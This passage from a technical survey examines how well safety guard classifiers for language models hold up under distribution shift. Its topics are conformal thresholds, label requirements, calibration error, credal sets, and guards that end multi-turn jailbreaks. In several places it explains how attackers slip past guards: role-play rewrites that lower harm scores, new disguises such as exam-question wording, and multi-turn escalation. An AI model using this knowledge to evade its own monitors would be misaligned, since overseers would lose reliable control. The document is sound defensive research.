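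In the bell-curve example, suppose permitted edits can lower a harm score by at most half a standard deviation. Lowering the original threshold by the same amount preserves the guarantee but raises the share of benign prompts stopped from 2.6% to 7.4%. Rewriting a plain request as role-play lowers its score by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. If 1.1 were also the maximum, lowering the threshold by that much would preserve the guarantee however many attackers did this, but the guard would stop about 20% of benign prompts. The operator would need a proof that no rewrite lowers the score by more than 1.1 standard deviations.

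Such proofs exist mainly for small numerical changes, such as slight alterations to an image's pixels. A common technique averages the score over random perturbations of the input. The distributions of perturbed inputs overlap for two nearby inputs, which limits how much their average scores can differ. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that this connects the problem to the divergence balls of Cauchois and colleagues, with a ball around each input's distribution of perturbations instead of around the whole population's distribution. For most divergences, including KL, the resulting bound is looser than one calculated directly, though it may be easier to compute.

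Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in pixels. One added word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the problem by defining regions in a guard classifier's representation space, the list of numbers that the network computes for a prompt just before its final decision. They collect the representations of known harmful prompts and draw a box around them. The final step of the classifier multiplies each coordinate $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a score. The lowest result anywhere in a box with bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ is therefore

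$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and fast.

Kezins and colleagues trained three guards from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, then built regions from 10,000 toxic texts. Every box configuration failed. The guards had given some of those texts scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, and a box that contains a missed text must fail. Running the guard on that text would have shown the same thing. Boxes also fitted Llama, the largest model, poorly. A single box built from its representations contained only 23% of held-out harmful texts.

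They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful representations and calculated what share of each distribution the guard would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are exact for the fitted Gaussians but do not bound the miss rate on real texts. On 100 held-out harmful texts at the same threshold, Llama caught all 100, BERT 86 and GPT-2 only 85, despite having the highest calculated share.

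A lower threshold raised BERT's certified share to 100% and GPT-2's to 98%. At that threshold, according to the paper's precision figures, BERT flagged 59 of 100 benign texts and GPT-2 flagged 83. The certificate also covers only the classifier's final step and the kinds of harm in the construction set. An attacker who rewrites a prompt changes its representation, and the proof does not guarantee that the new representation stays inside the certified region.

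## What cannot be guaranteed without labels from deployment

Every guarantee under distribution shift so far has relied on a stated limit on how attacks change. If an operator cannot state such a limit, no amount of unlabelled traffic can guarantee a low miss rate unless the guard stops every kind of prompt that might be an attack. Labelled deployment prompts can restore the guarantee, as long as attacks stay the same while the operator collects and uses the labels.

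### Two scenarios with the same traffic

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* by constructing two deployment distributions that look identical without labels. Suppose a guard screens 100,000 deployment prompts, including 100 attacks of familiar kinds and 1,000 prompts in a new style, such as requests worded as exam questions, to which it gives low harm scores. In the school scenario, all 1,000 are benign and come from a school that has started to use the model. In the attack scenario, all 1,000 are harmful and come from attackers who have found a new disguise. The prompt text and the old labelled examples are the same in both scenarios, so a method without deployment labels has to treat the new style the same way in both.

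With a 5% target, the guard may miss at most 55 of the 1,100 attacks in the attack scenario, so it must flag at least 945 of the new-style prompts. It then flags 945 in the school scenario as well, where all of them are false alarms. In general, let $m$ be the new style's share of traffic and $\theta$ its share of attacks in the attack scenario. If $\theta$ is greater than the target $\alpha$, the share of traffic that the guard flags unnecessarily in the school scenario is at least

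$$\beta = m\,\frac{\theta-\alpha}{\theta}.$$

Here $m$ is 1% and $\theta$ is 1,000/1,100, so $\beta$ is 0.945%. Neither randomizing the guard's decisions nor collecting more unlabelled prompts lowers this bound. More unlabelled prompts only give a more precise estimate of the new style's share of traffic.

The bound allows the guard to handle the new style separately, but a guard with a single threshold for all prompts could do far worse. Suppose harm scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the new style scores on average only one standard deviation above other benign prompts. To catch 945 of the 1,000, the guard would have to set its threshold so low that it stopped about 73% of the other benign prompts.

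The guard must return more labels per prompt as more of the traffic is in doubt. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, considers the extreme case in which any labelling of the deployment inputs is possible. A method that guarantees marginal coverage of $1-\alpha$ without deployment labels must, in the worst case, return at least $1-\alpha$ times the number of possible labels on average. With two labels and a 5% error target, that is 1.9 labels per prompt. The traffic might be all harmful or all benign, so the guard must include each label at least 95% of the time. Including each label at random with 95% probability would give the same coverage and the same average number of labels.

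Knowing that exactly 0.1% of traffic is harmful would not make class-conditional coverage easier to guarantee. If the traffic is divided into 1,000 equal groups, and any one of them might contain all the attacks and nothing else, the guard has to flag 95% of every group, and therefore 95% of all traffic. This result assumes that any prompt could be harmful, even an ordinary request for a recipe. Operators can rule that out for most traffic, so the exam-question example is more realistic. In that example, the guard has to flag nearly all the prompts whose status is in doubt.

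### Assumptions that exclude one of the scenarios

Han and colleagues stress that their result applies only when nothing links the old labels to the new ones. Covariate shift provides such a link if the new style already occurred in the calibration data, because the old labels then show whether it is harmful. Label shift provides another because it assumes that attackers use each style as often as before, which rules out a sudden switch to exam questions. Unlabelled traffic can sometimes disprove label shift, because the new traffic must be a mixture of the old benign and old harmful prompts if label shift holds. But unlabelled traffic gives no evidence about whether the labelling rule has stayed the same, as covariate shift requires.

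The operator might instead limit how many of the new-style prompts could be attacks, but the limit would have to be very tight. If 100 of the 1,000 might be attacks, and these could be any 100, the guard may miss only 10 of the 200 attacks, so it has to flag at least 900 of the new-style prompts. It could pass all 1,000 only if at most five were attacks and it caught every familiar attack.

Doula's method uses the model's confidence in place of the missing labels. It compares confidence on calibration and deployment inputs, then lowers the permitted error rate by the difference plus a margin for sampling error. The guarantee assumes that the scores of the true labels have worsened by at most that difference plus a small allowance. The guard's confidence is identical in the school and attack scenarios, so the method cannot distinguish them. Because the new style makes up only 1% of traffic,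 one extra percentage point of allowance would make the assumption hold in both scenarios, but that point could amount to 1,000 missed attacks. Doula acknowledges that other approaches, such as assuming covariate shift, also replace one structural assumption with another.

### How many labels restore the guarantee

If the operator labels harmful prompts from deployment and later attacks are exchangeable with them, ordinary calibration works again. As Han and colleagues note, a finite threshold (one that does not block everything) requires at least $\lceil 1/\alpha \rceil - 1$ labelled examples of the harmful class for a miss rate of $\alpha$, or 19 for a rate of 5%.

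Nineteen labels give a valid but poor threshold, because it is the lowest of only 19 scores. The true miss rate averages 5% over possible samples but exceeds 10% in about one sample in seven. If the average attack scores three standard deviations above the average benign prompt, the guard also stops about 15% of benign prompts on average, compared with about 9% with 499 labels.

Han and colleagues propose an audit that limits the error rate of every class at once with high confidence. For $K$ classes and an acceptable failure probability of $\delta$, it gives a finite threshold only if the number of labels $m_c$ in each class satisfies

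$$(1-\alpha)^{m_c} \le \frac{\delta}{2K}.$$

The factor of 2 reserves half of the failure probability for a second guarantee, that the thresholds are not much more cautious than necessary. With two classes, a 5% target and 90% confidence, the audit needs 72 labels from each class.

Finding harmful prompts is usually harder than deciding how many to use. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who labels prompts at random must label about 19,000 to find 19 harmful ones. The table gives the minimum number of harmful prompts needed for several aims, assuming the classifier misses none of them.

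| Aim | Harmful prompts needed | Random prompts to label if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% miss rate on average | 19 | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| 5% miss rate with 90% confidence | 45 | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| 5% error in both classes with 90% confidence, using the audit | 72 | 72,000 | 720,000 |
| 1% miss rate on average | 99 | 99,000 | 990,000 |
| 1% miss rate with 90% confidence | 230 | 230,000 | 2.3 million |

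The last two columns are averages. A batch of 19,000 prompts contains at least 19 harmful ones only slightly more than half the time. The operator would need about 26,700 prompts for a 95% chance of getting that many.

Reviewers also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly mark one benign prompt in 1,000 as harmful, reviewing 19,000 prompts produces about 19 mislabeled benign prompts alongside the 19 real attacks. With these 38 labels and a 5% target, the threshold still has to be the lowest score among them. That score would probably belong to a benign prompt, and the guard would then block roughly 95% of benign traffic.

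Han and colleagues prove that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal threshold takes a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. With $K$ classes, the total grows as $K\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$. No method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in general, but the proof does not cover methods that choose what to label as they go.

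A few new labels can be worse than many old ones if the shift is mild. Han and colleagues calibrated an action-recognition model with 60 classes on recordings of some people and tested it on others, with a 90% coverage target. Old thresholds, based on about 334 examples per class, averaged 79% coverage on the worst-covered tenth of classes. Thresholds based on 19 new labels per class averaged 76%, and the average prediction set grew from 4.6 classes to 7.0. The new labels did better than the old ones once there were about 42 per class. Under a more severe shift, to recordings from a different sensor, the old thresholds covered the worst class only 0.1% of the time.

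### Targeted labelling and its bias

Labelling only the prompts with the highest harm scores saves labels but understates the miss rate. Suppose that 100,000 prompts contain 100 attacks, and that 90 of these attacks are among the 2,000 highest-scoring prompts. Labelling only those 2,000 finds 90 attacks with a fiftieth of the labels, but the other 10 can never enter the calibration set. If the operator sets a threshold that misses 5% of the attacks found, the guard also misses the other 10, so the true miss rate is about 14.5%.

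The standard correction is to select each prompt for labelling with a known, nonzero probability $q(x)$ and to weight each labelled prompt by $1/q(x)$. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses this idea to calibrate on live traffic and gives safety classifiers for language models as an application. In the example, the operator could label all 2,000 high-scoring prompts and a random 2% of the remaining 98,000. Each low-scoring attack in the sample would then count as 50.

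This removes the bias, but the estimate then varies widely between samples. In 82% of samples, the operator finds none of the 10 low-scoring attacks and estimates that there are none. In the rest, the operator usually finds one and estimates that there are 50. *Importance Weighted Active Learning (2008)*, an early work on the technique, calls controlling this variance the biggest challenge. Labelling the same number of prompts at random would find only about four attacks in total, but on average it would find twice as many low-scoring ones, so it would measure misses more reliably.

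Xu and colleagues treat certification as a series of bets. For each candidate threshold, they track an imaginary gambler's wealth,

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\Big(1 + \kappa_i\Big(\alpha - \frac{L_i}{q_i(X_i)}R_i\Big)\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$, $L_i$ is 1 if the operator labels that prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_i$ is the size of the bet. If the average loss is at least $\alpha$, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The operator can therefore accept a threshold as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\delta$ for it and every more cautious one. The resulting guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can keep updating the threshold.

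The method limits the average loss over all traffic. If the loss is 1 when a harmful prompt passes, this average is the joint rate, the share of all prompts that are harmful and pass, rather than the miss rate, the share of harmful prompts that pass. When one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a 5% miss rate corresponds to a joint rate of 0.005%. Certifying that joint rate with 90% confidence takes about 46,000 labelled prompts, even if no harmful prompt passes. Labelling only a random 2% of traffic does not reduce the number of labels needed, because the bet must then be no larger than about 1/50 to keep the wealth from becoming negative. Certification then takes 2.3 million prompts, of which the operator labels about 46,000.

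In experiments, Xu and colleagues' targeted policies needed fewer labels than simple baselines. But this reduction depends on predicting where losses will occur, and an unfamiliar attack is difficult to predict. Their guarantee also assumes that all deployment prompts are independent draws from one distribution. Weighting also cannot correct for attacks that come from user reports or red teams, because nobody knows how likely such prompts were to enter the sample.

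### Why past labels cannot protect every decision

Even an operator who labels every past prompt does not know what attackers will do next. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, studies sequential predictions where the true answer arrives after each one. The goal is that, with high probability, every prediction set in the stream has a true error rate of at most $\alpha$. Fang proves that no procedure with bounded prediction sets can achieve this under unknown shifts.

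The proof concerns numerical predictions. A bounded set almost certainly lies within some range from $-K$ to $K$, but the next outcome may suddenly fall far outside that range. The procedure chooses the set before the shift is visible, so the set's error rate is then close to 100%.

With two labels, every set is finite, so the theorem does not apply as stated. But its argument still works if the set containing both labels replaces the unbounded set. If the guard returns {benign} with probability greater than $\delta$ at some step, and all prompts at that step are attacks, every {benign} set is wrong and the guarantee fails. The argument requires that a shift can be of any size and come at any time without warning. A cap on the density ratio would rule out such a shift, so the theorem does not bind an operator who can justify a cap.

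Fang shows that a limit on average error over time is still possible, because one failure raises an average over $t$ steps by at most $1/t$. A procedure that guarantees such a limit under every possible shift must leave room for the next set to be wrong. Let $\nu_i$ be the true error rate of set $i$. Except with probability $\delta$, the procedure may issue an informative set at step $t$ only if

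$$\sum_{i<t}\nu_i + 1 \le \alpha t.$$

With a 5% target, this rules out informative sets for the first 19 steps. Fang's algorithm waits longer because it has to estimate the true error rates from observed errors. In simulations with 10,000 steps and two abrupt shifts, its most efficient version kept the running average below 5% in all 500 runs. It returned uninformative sets for 16% of the first 4,000 steps and 3% of the later ones.

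For a guard, the average should again include only attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, waiting for nineteen attacks means blocking or reviewing about 19,000 prompts before passing any. At 95% confidence, the version of Fang's algorithm from the simulations would need about 310 attacks, or 310,000 prompts. The operator would also have to find and label every attack afterwards, including those the guard missed.

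A guard with a low average miss rate can also fail many times in a row. If it has missed 10 of 1,000 attacks, it can miss the next 42 and still have an average miss rate below 5%. Averaging over a recent window would reveal this sooner, but guaranteeing that average can make the prediction sets uninformative. With a fixed window of 500 steps, Fang's procedure returned uninformative sets 96% of the time.

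### The abstention floor

Some systems can decline to answer, or send difficult cases to a person. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum share of cases that such a system must decline. Let $\mu$ be the error rate without abstention and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable error rate among the answers that the system still gives. If $\mu > \alpha$ and the system answers a share $p$ of cases, its errors on those cases make up at most $\alpha p$ of the total. Even if every declined case would have been an error, $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, and therefore

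$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In one of Kotte's examples, a language model that extracts names from news text has an error rate of 24%. To reach 10% on the cases it answers, it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of all cases. If the operator counts errors as a share of all cases, including those sent to reviewers, and the reviewers make no mistakes, the minimum is 14%.

The floor follows from arithmetic, so it holds for every method and every distribution. But the operator needs labels to know $\mu$, because a shift can change it. The floor is optimistic, since a system can reach it only if every case it declines is a complete error. If the system's scores contain no information about errors, it has to decline everything.

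The role-play attacks from the previous section, which raised the guard's miss rate from 5% to 12.5%, show how far a guard can be from this minimum. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, a reviewer who knew which attacks the guard had missed would need to see only 7 or 8 of them to bring the miss rate back to 5%. An operator who instead lowers the threshold to choose prompts for review would also send about 5,200 benign ones, assuming the bell curves from that section.

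Kotte also argues that a system which learns about errors only from the answers it gives cannot guarantee a limit on their average error rate at all times under arbitrary shift. An adversary can make the first answer wrong, so the average starts at 100%. The proof also holds if the system has labels for declined cases, although Kotte attributes the result to their absence, because the system must still choose its first answer before learning whether it is correct. With labels for every case, Kotte's alternative can bound the average error of all past cases above a threshold, including those it declined. When the error rate before abstention was far above the target, as in all sixteen of Kotte's transfer tests, this alternative avoided violations by declining everything.

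## Experiments on confidence scores and credal sets under shift

Conformal guarantees hold even when a guard's probabilities are inaccurate, but many other uses of those probabilities depend on their accuracy. Examples include sending every prompt below 90% confidence to review and building a credal interval from several guards' outputs. In recent tests, the probabilities were often off by 10 to 30 percentage points on ordinary benchmarks, and sometimes by much more on unfamiliar attacks and formats.

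### How far confidence is from accuracy

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted label, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a guard averages 97% confidence on 800 prompts and classifies 87% of them correctly, and averages 70% confidence on another 200 and classifies 75% of those correctly. Its ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

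Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured ECE for nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard, and on responses from 11.4 to 28.0. ECE also differed greatly between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0 points on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark and 68.1 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

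Some newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE at 8.8 points, compared with 10.9 for WildGuard and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and checks whether it can reconstruct them better by assuming the text is safe or by assuming it is unsafe. Qwen3Guard was still slightly better at ranking harmful texts above benign ones, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard. A conformal threshold depends only on the ranking, so Qwen3Guard may be the better guard to calibrate this way, even though its probabilities are worse.

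A classifier with a low ECE can also make confident mistakes or miss many harmful items. Llama Guard 4 had a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard in the same comparison, but its log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 3.5 times as high. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (12.7 points) but the highest miss rate (54%). Its ECE was 31.0 points on harmful items and 6.3 points on benign items. An operator worried about misuse should therefore measure calibration on harmful prompts separately.

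Published figures for the same guard can also disagree. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8 points and an F1 of 66.1, whereas *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.5 points and an F1 of 78.8. Lek and colleagues used strict mode, and a different treatment of "controversial" content could explain much of the gap. If so, an ECE figure applies to a guard under a particular labelling policy and can become outdated when that policy changes.

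### New attacks, new models and new formats

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9 points. Overconfidence, the usual explanation, cannot account for most of this gap. That F1 score means at most about 13% of the guard's decisions were wrong, so wrong decisions can add at most about 13 points to the ECE. The remaining 21 points or more must come from correct decisions that had too little confidence. A rule that sends low-confidence prompts to review would therefore also send many that the guard had classified correctly.

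An output guard that an operator has checked on one model's responses may be badly calibrated after that model is replaced. On responses to jailbreaks, Llama Guard's expected calibration error was 10.5 points when the responses came from Llama 2 and 49.4 points when they came from Solar. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 points across ten response models.

Changing only the prompt can have a similar effect. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe prompt. Qwen3Guard flagged the responses 42 percentage points more often after unsafe prompts, WildGuard 31 points more often and LLaDA-Guard 6 points more often. The increase was less than one point for NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging responses.

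The largest failures came from new input formats. Pham and colleagues tested guards on records of AI agents' actions and on inputs with a custom policy. All six public guards had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard's ECE rose from 2–9 points on ordinary prompts and responses to 40–49 points on the new formats. It also stopped detecting most of the harm, with an F1 score of 9.8 on the agent records.

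Pham and colleagues then retrained that guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, with a penalty for confidence that exceeded its reliability across formats. ECE on the three benchmarks was 6 to 10 points with the penalty, compared with 25 to 38 points without it. F1 changed by about two points at most, so the penalty improved calibration with little effect on the decisions. The training data included synthetic agent records, so the experiment tests transfer to new versions of a familiar format, a milder shift than a wholly new kind of input.

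### Recalibration does not change the ranking

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the model less confident. Hu fitted one constant per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

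Liu and colleagues instead fitted the temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. No guard's average ECE fell by more than 3.3 points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4 to 14.5. The two experiments used different models, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a temperature fitted on familiar data helps much less after a shift.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that the guard gives that label when the input is empty. WildGuard gives a single blank space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushes all its scores strongly towards unsafe. The correction lowered WildGuard's ECE from 6.3 to 0.1 points on HarmBench but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 on OpenAI Moderation, which also contains benign prompts.

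With two labels, each repair applies a single increasing function to every prompt's score. This preserves the order of the prompts, so a conformal threshold set after the repair blocks the same prompts as one set before it. Recalibration can make a 90% confidence rule more meaningful, but it cannot lower the false alarm rate at a given miss rate.

If the operator sends a fixed share of prompts to review, starting with those on which the classifier is least confident, temperature scaling doesn't change which prompts are sent, because it preserves their order by confidence. When Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling would leave all four error rates unchanged, but contextual calibration could change them, because it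 shifts every score towards one label and so changes which prompts are closest to an even split.

### What saturated scores do to a threshold

Scores that crowd near 1 can still be useful if they differ. A guard that scores one prompt 0.9991 and another 0.9997 still ranks them, and a conformal threshold can fall between the two. Tied scores are a problem because no threshold can separate them.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examines GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all of its verdict scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful inputs it catches.

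Suppose a guard gives a score of one to 88% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones, and a score of zero to the rest. The operator can block nothing, block only the prompts that score one, or block everything, so the only possible miss rates are 100%, 12% and 0%. With 499 harmful calibration prompts and a 5% target miss rate, the conformal rule allows 24 misses, but about 60 of the prompts score zero. The rule therefore sets the threshold to zero, and the guard satisfies the guarantee by blocking all traffic.

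The operator can get intermediate settings by breaking ties at random, but these settings perform poorly. The table compares the saturated guard with a graded guard whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width. Both guards stop 10% of benign prompts at a 12% miss rate.

| Requirement | Saturated guard | Saturated guard with random tie-breaking | Graded guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of at most 12% | stops 10% of benign prompts | stops 10% | stops 10% |
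| Miss rate of at most 5% | stops 100% of benign prompts | stops 62.5% | stops 21% |
| False alarm rate of at most 1% | catches no harmful prompts | catches 9% | catches 55% |

In the last row, random tie-breaking keeps a tenth of the guard's original recall, the same proportion that Na measured. The two guards could score the same on a benchmark that reports only accuracy or F1 at one threshold.

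Saturation also makes any adjustment for shift abrupt. If the target is to miss at most 15% of attacks and 12% of attacks score zero, the operator of the saturated guard can block only prompts that score one, which stops 10% of benign prompts. If reweighting or new labels then raise the estimated share of attacks that score zero to 16%, the operator has to block either every prompt or a random share of those that score zero. With a graded guard, the operator could lower the threshold slightly.

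If the ties come only from rounding, ranking prompts by the difference between the raw scores for "harmful" and "harmless" would remove them. A reasoning guard may have a deeper problem, because its written reasoning has usually settled the answer before it gives the verdict. The operator could generate the reasoning several times and use the share of harmful verdicts as a score. This would not help much with GuardReasoner, because two independently generated chains of reasoning led to different verdicts on only 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images.

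Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score in one step without written reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3 points, and removing the half of cases with the lowest confidence cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. It also detected harmful responses slightly better overall than GuardReasoner. However, the two guards have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of written reasoning.

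### Credal sets on clean data

A credal set could help where a single probability is overconfident, because disagreement within an ensemble widens the set. Javanmardi and colleagues tested this with their Bernoulli prediction sets, which include each label with a probability chosen by a linear program. They trained 20 networks per dataset, discarded the 8 whose predictions were furthest from the average, and used the range of the other 12 networks' predictions as the credal set. As a baseline, they averaged those 12 networks' predictions into one distribution and applied adaptive prediction sets.

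The table shows results for both methods before calibration, with a target of 90% conditional coverage. Each cell gives the share of inputs that reached the target and the average number of labels per set.

| Dataset | Credal set | Average of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 labels) | 52%, 1.09 labels | 48%, 0.99 labels |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs, 3 labels) | 61%, 2.00 labels | 44%, 1.77 labels |
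| QualityMRI (medical images, 2 labels) | 33%, 1.36 labels | 17%, 1.24 labels |

On all three datasets, the credal sets came closer to the target and had larger prediction sets. Neither method was close to reliable on its own. After calibration with first-order data, the difference disappeared, and both methods reached the target on 90% to 94% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

Credal sets with a validity guarantee were even less informative on ChaosNLI than on CIFAR-10. At 90% validity, the prediction sets contained an average of 2.69 of the three labels. Including each label with 90% probability, without looking at the sentences, would give an average of 2.70. Lowering the validity level to 70% reduced the average only to 2.63.

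When an operator has only one label per input, calibration can treat that label as if it were the whole distribution. This raised the share of inputs that reached the target from 61% to 90% on ChaosNLI and from 33% to 77% on QualityMRI, but it did not help on CIFAR-10. The uncalibrated CIFAR-10 sets already contained the observed label 90% of the time, which is probably why calibration did not enlarge them.

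### Corrupted images after calibration on clean ones

The shift experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificially damaged images. Javanmardi and colleagues calibrated on clean images and tested on images with three levels of random noise. First-order calibration aimed for 90% conditional coverage on 90% of images, and ordinary calibration, which uses one label per image, aimed only for 90% marginal coverage. Each cell in the table below gives marginal coverage and the average number of labels in the prediction set, out of ten.

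| Method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set, first-order calibration | 98%, 1.45 | 96%, 2.59 | 77%, 3.52 | 67%, 3.57 |
| Ensemble average, first-order calibration | 99%, 1.40 | 96%, 2.46 | 75%, 3.32 | 64%, 3.30 |
| Credal set, ordinary calibration | 90%, 1.09 | 87%, 1.62 | 60%, 2.08 | 48%, 2.10 |
| Ensemble average, ordinary calibration | 90%, 1.01 | 84%, 1.31 | 51%, 1.56 | 38%, 1.53 |

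Credal sets grew under shift, but far too little to maintain coverage. With ordinary calibration, the average prediction set almost doubled in size between clean images and severity 5, yet the sets at severity 5 omitted the true label 52% of the time instead of 10%. First-order calibration started from a more cautious setting, so its coverage stayed higher throughout, but its error rate still rose from 2% to 33%. The share of images with at least 90% conditional coverage fell from 90% to 57%.

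The sets also almost stopped growing while errors continued to increase. From severity 3 to severity 5, coverage fell by 10 percentage points with first-order calibration and by 12 with ordinary calibration, but the credal prediction sets grew by only 0.05 and 0.02 labels. The networks became less accurate without disagreeing much more. An operator who relied on set size to detect deterioration would have noticed it up to severity 3 but missed the further decline.

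With ordinary calibration, the credal sets reached 48% coverage at severity 5, compared with 38% for the ensemble average. Most of this advantage seems to come from including more labels. At the same severity, a less common calibration of the ensemble average gave 43% coverage with 1.79 labels on average, and first-order calibration gave 64% with 3.30. Linear interpolation between those two results gives about 47% coverage at 2.10 labels, the average size of the credal sets, which nearly matches their actual coverage. The agreement is similar at severity 3. The credal sets' real benefit was that they grew more on their own, which is useful to an operator who doesn't know that a shift has happened.

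With first-order calibration, even this benefit was small. Both methods reached the conditional target on 68% of images at severity 3 and 57% at severity 5. The credal sets had marginal coverage two or three points higher but also included slightly more labels, and these differences were no larger than the variation between random calibration splits.

This corruption test uses images, and none of Javanmardi and colleagues' datasets involves harmful prompts. The guard studies by Liu, Lek, Pham, Hu and Na evaluate single probabilities, not credal sets or second-order distributions. Therefore, none of these experiments measures how a credal or evidential misuse classifier behaves under shift.

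Guards will probably have more trouble than image classifiers. An attacker can search for wordings that every member of an ensemble confidently classifies as benign, whereas random noise is not designed to fool the networks. Even when a guard's credal interval widens, its prediction set can only grow to {benign, harmful}, so the extra caution requires the operator to review or block more prompts.

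## Experiments with conformal thresholds on misuse detectors

Four systems from 2026 apply conformal thresholds to working misuse detectors. One ends conversations, one blocks an agent's actions on a phone, one filters email and one checks the arguments of tool calls. They rely on the same mathematics but limit different error rates, and only the first directly limits the share of attacks that succeed.

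### Ending a conversation before it turns harmful

In a multi-turn jailbreak, an attacker starts with harmless questions and works towards a harmful one, so each prompt may look harmless on its own. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) therefore calibrates on whole conversations. After each turn, its guard scores the conversation so far, with low scores meaning danger. If the score is at or below a threshold $\lambda$, the guard withholds the latest response and ends the conversation.

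The calibration set contains only malicious conversations, each with a label for the first harmful response. The loss is 1 if the user sees that response. Raising $\lambda$ can only end a conversation earlier, so the loss never rises and conformal risk control applies. The calculation reduces to the usual rank rule. If the first harmful response in conversation $i$ comes at turn $h_i$, the guard stops it in time exactly when $\lambda$ is at least

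$$C_i = \min_{t \le h_i} s(z_{i,1:t}),$$

where $s(z_{i,1:t})$ is the score after turn $t$. The operator sorts these values and picks the lowest threshold that stops enough conversations. With 416 calibration conversations and a 5% target, the guard may miss 19.

Under this loss, any stop counts as a success, even one caused by a false alarm on a harmless opening question. A malicious conversation also counts as a success if the main model refuses every harmful request. The guarantee therefore covers the guard and the model together, and an operator who switches to a more compliant model has to recalibrate. To isolate the guard's contribution, Zhang and colleagues also tested versions in which they prompted the main model to comply with attacks.

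The scores came from existing classifiers such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, alone or combined with a measure of how far the latest turn is from a collection of harmless turns. In two of the three test data sources, a language model used 13 known strategies to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. The third contained prompts from human red-teamers with simulated replies, along with ordinary conversations from WildChat.

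Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, and found no violation beyond sampling error. All 78 share six test sets with 86 to 208 malicious conversations each, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. At a 5% attack success rate, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the largest sets and nearly 5 for the smallest. The tests could therefore detect a large violation, but not a true attack success rate of 7%.

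The false refusal rate needed to limit successful attacks depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. With the compliant models and a 5% false refusal rate on benign conversations, the guard let through 3.4% of the attacks on GPT-5, 12.5% of those on Gemini and 47.2% of the human-written ones. Even at a 15% false refusal rate, it let through at least 19.1% of the human-written attacks. An operator could guarantee that at most 5% of such attacks succeed, but only by refusing more than 15% of benign conversations.

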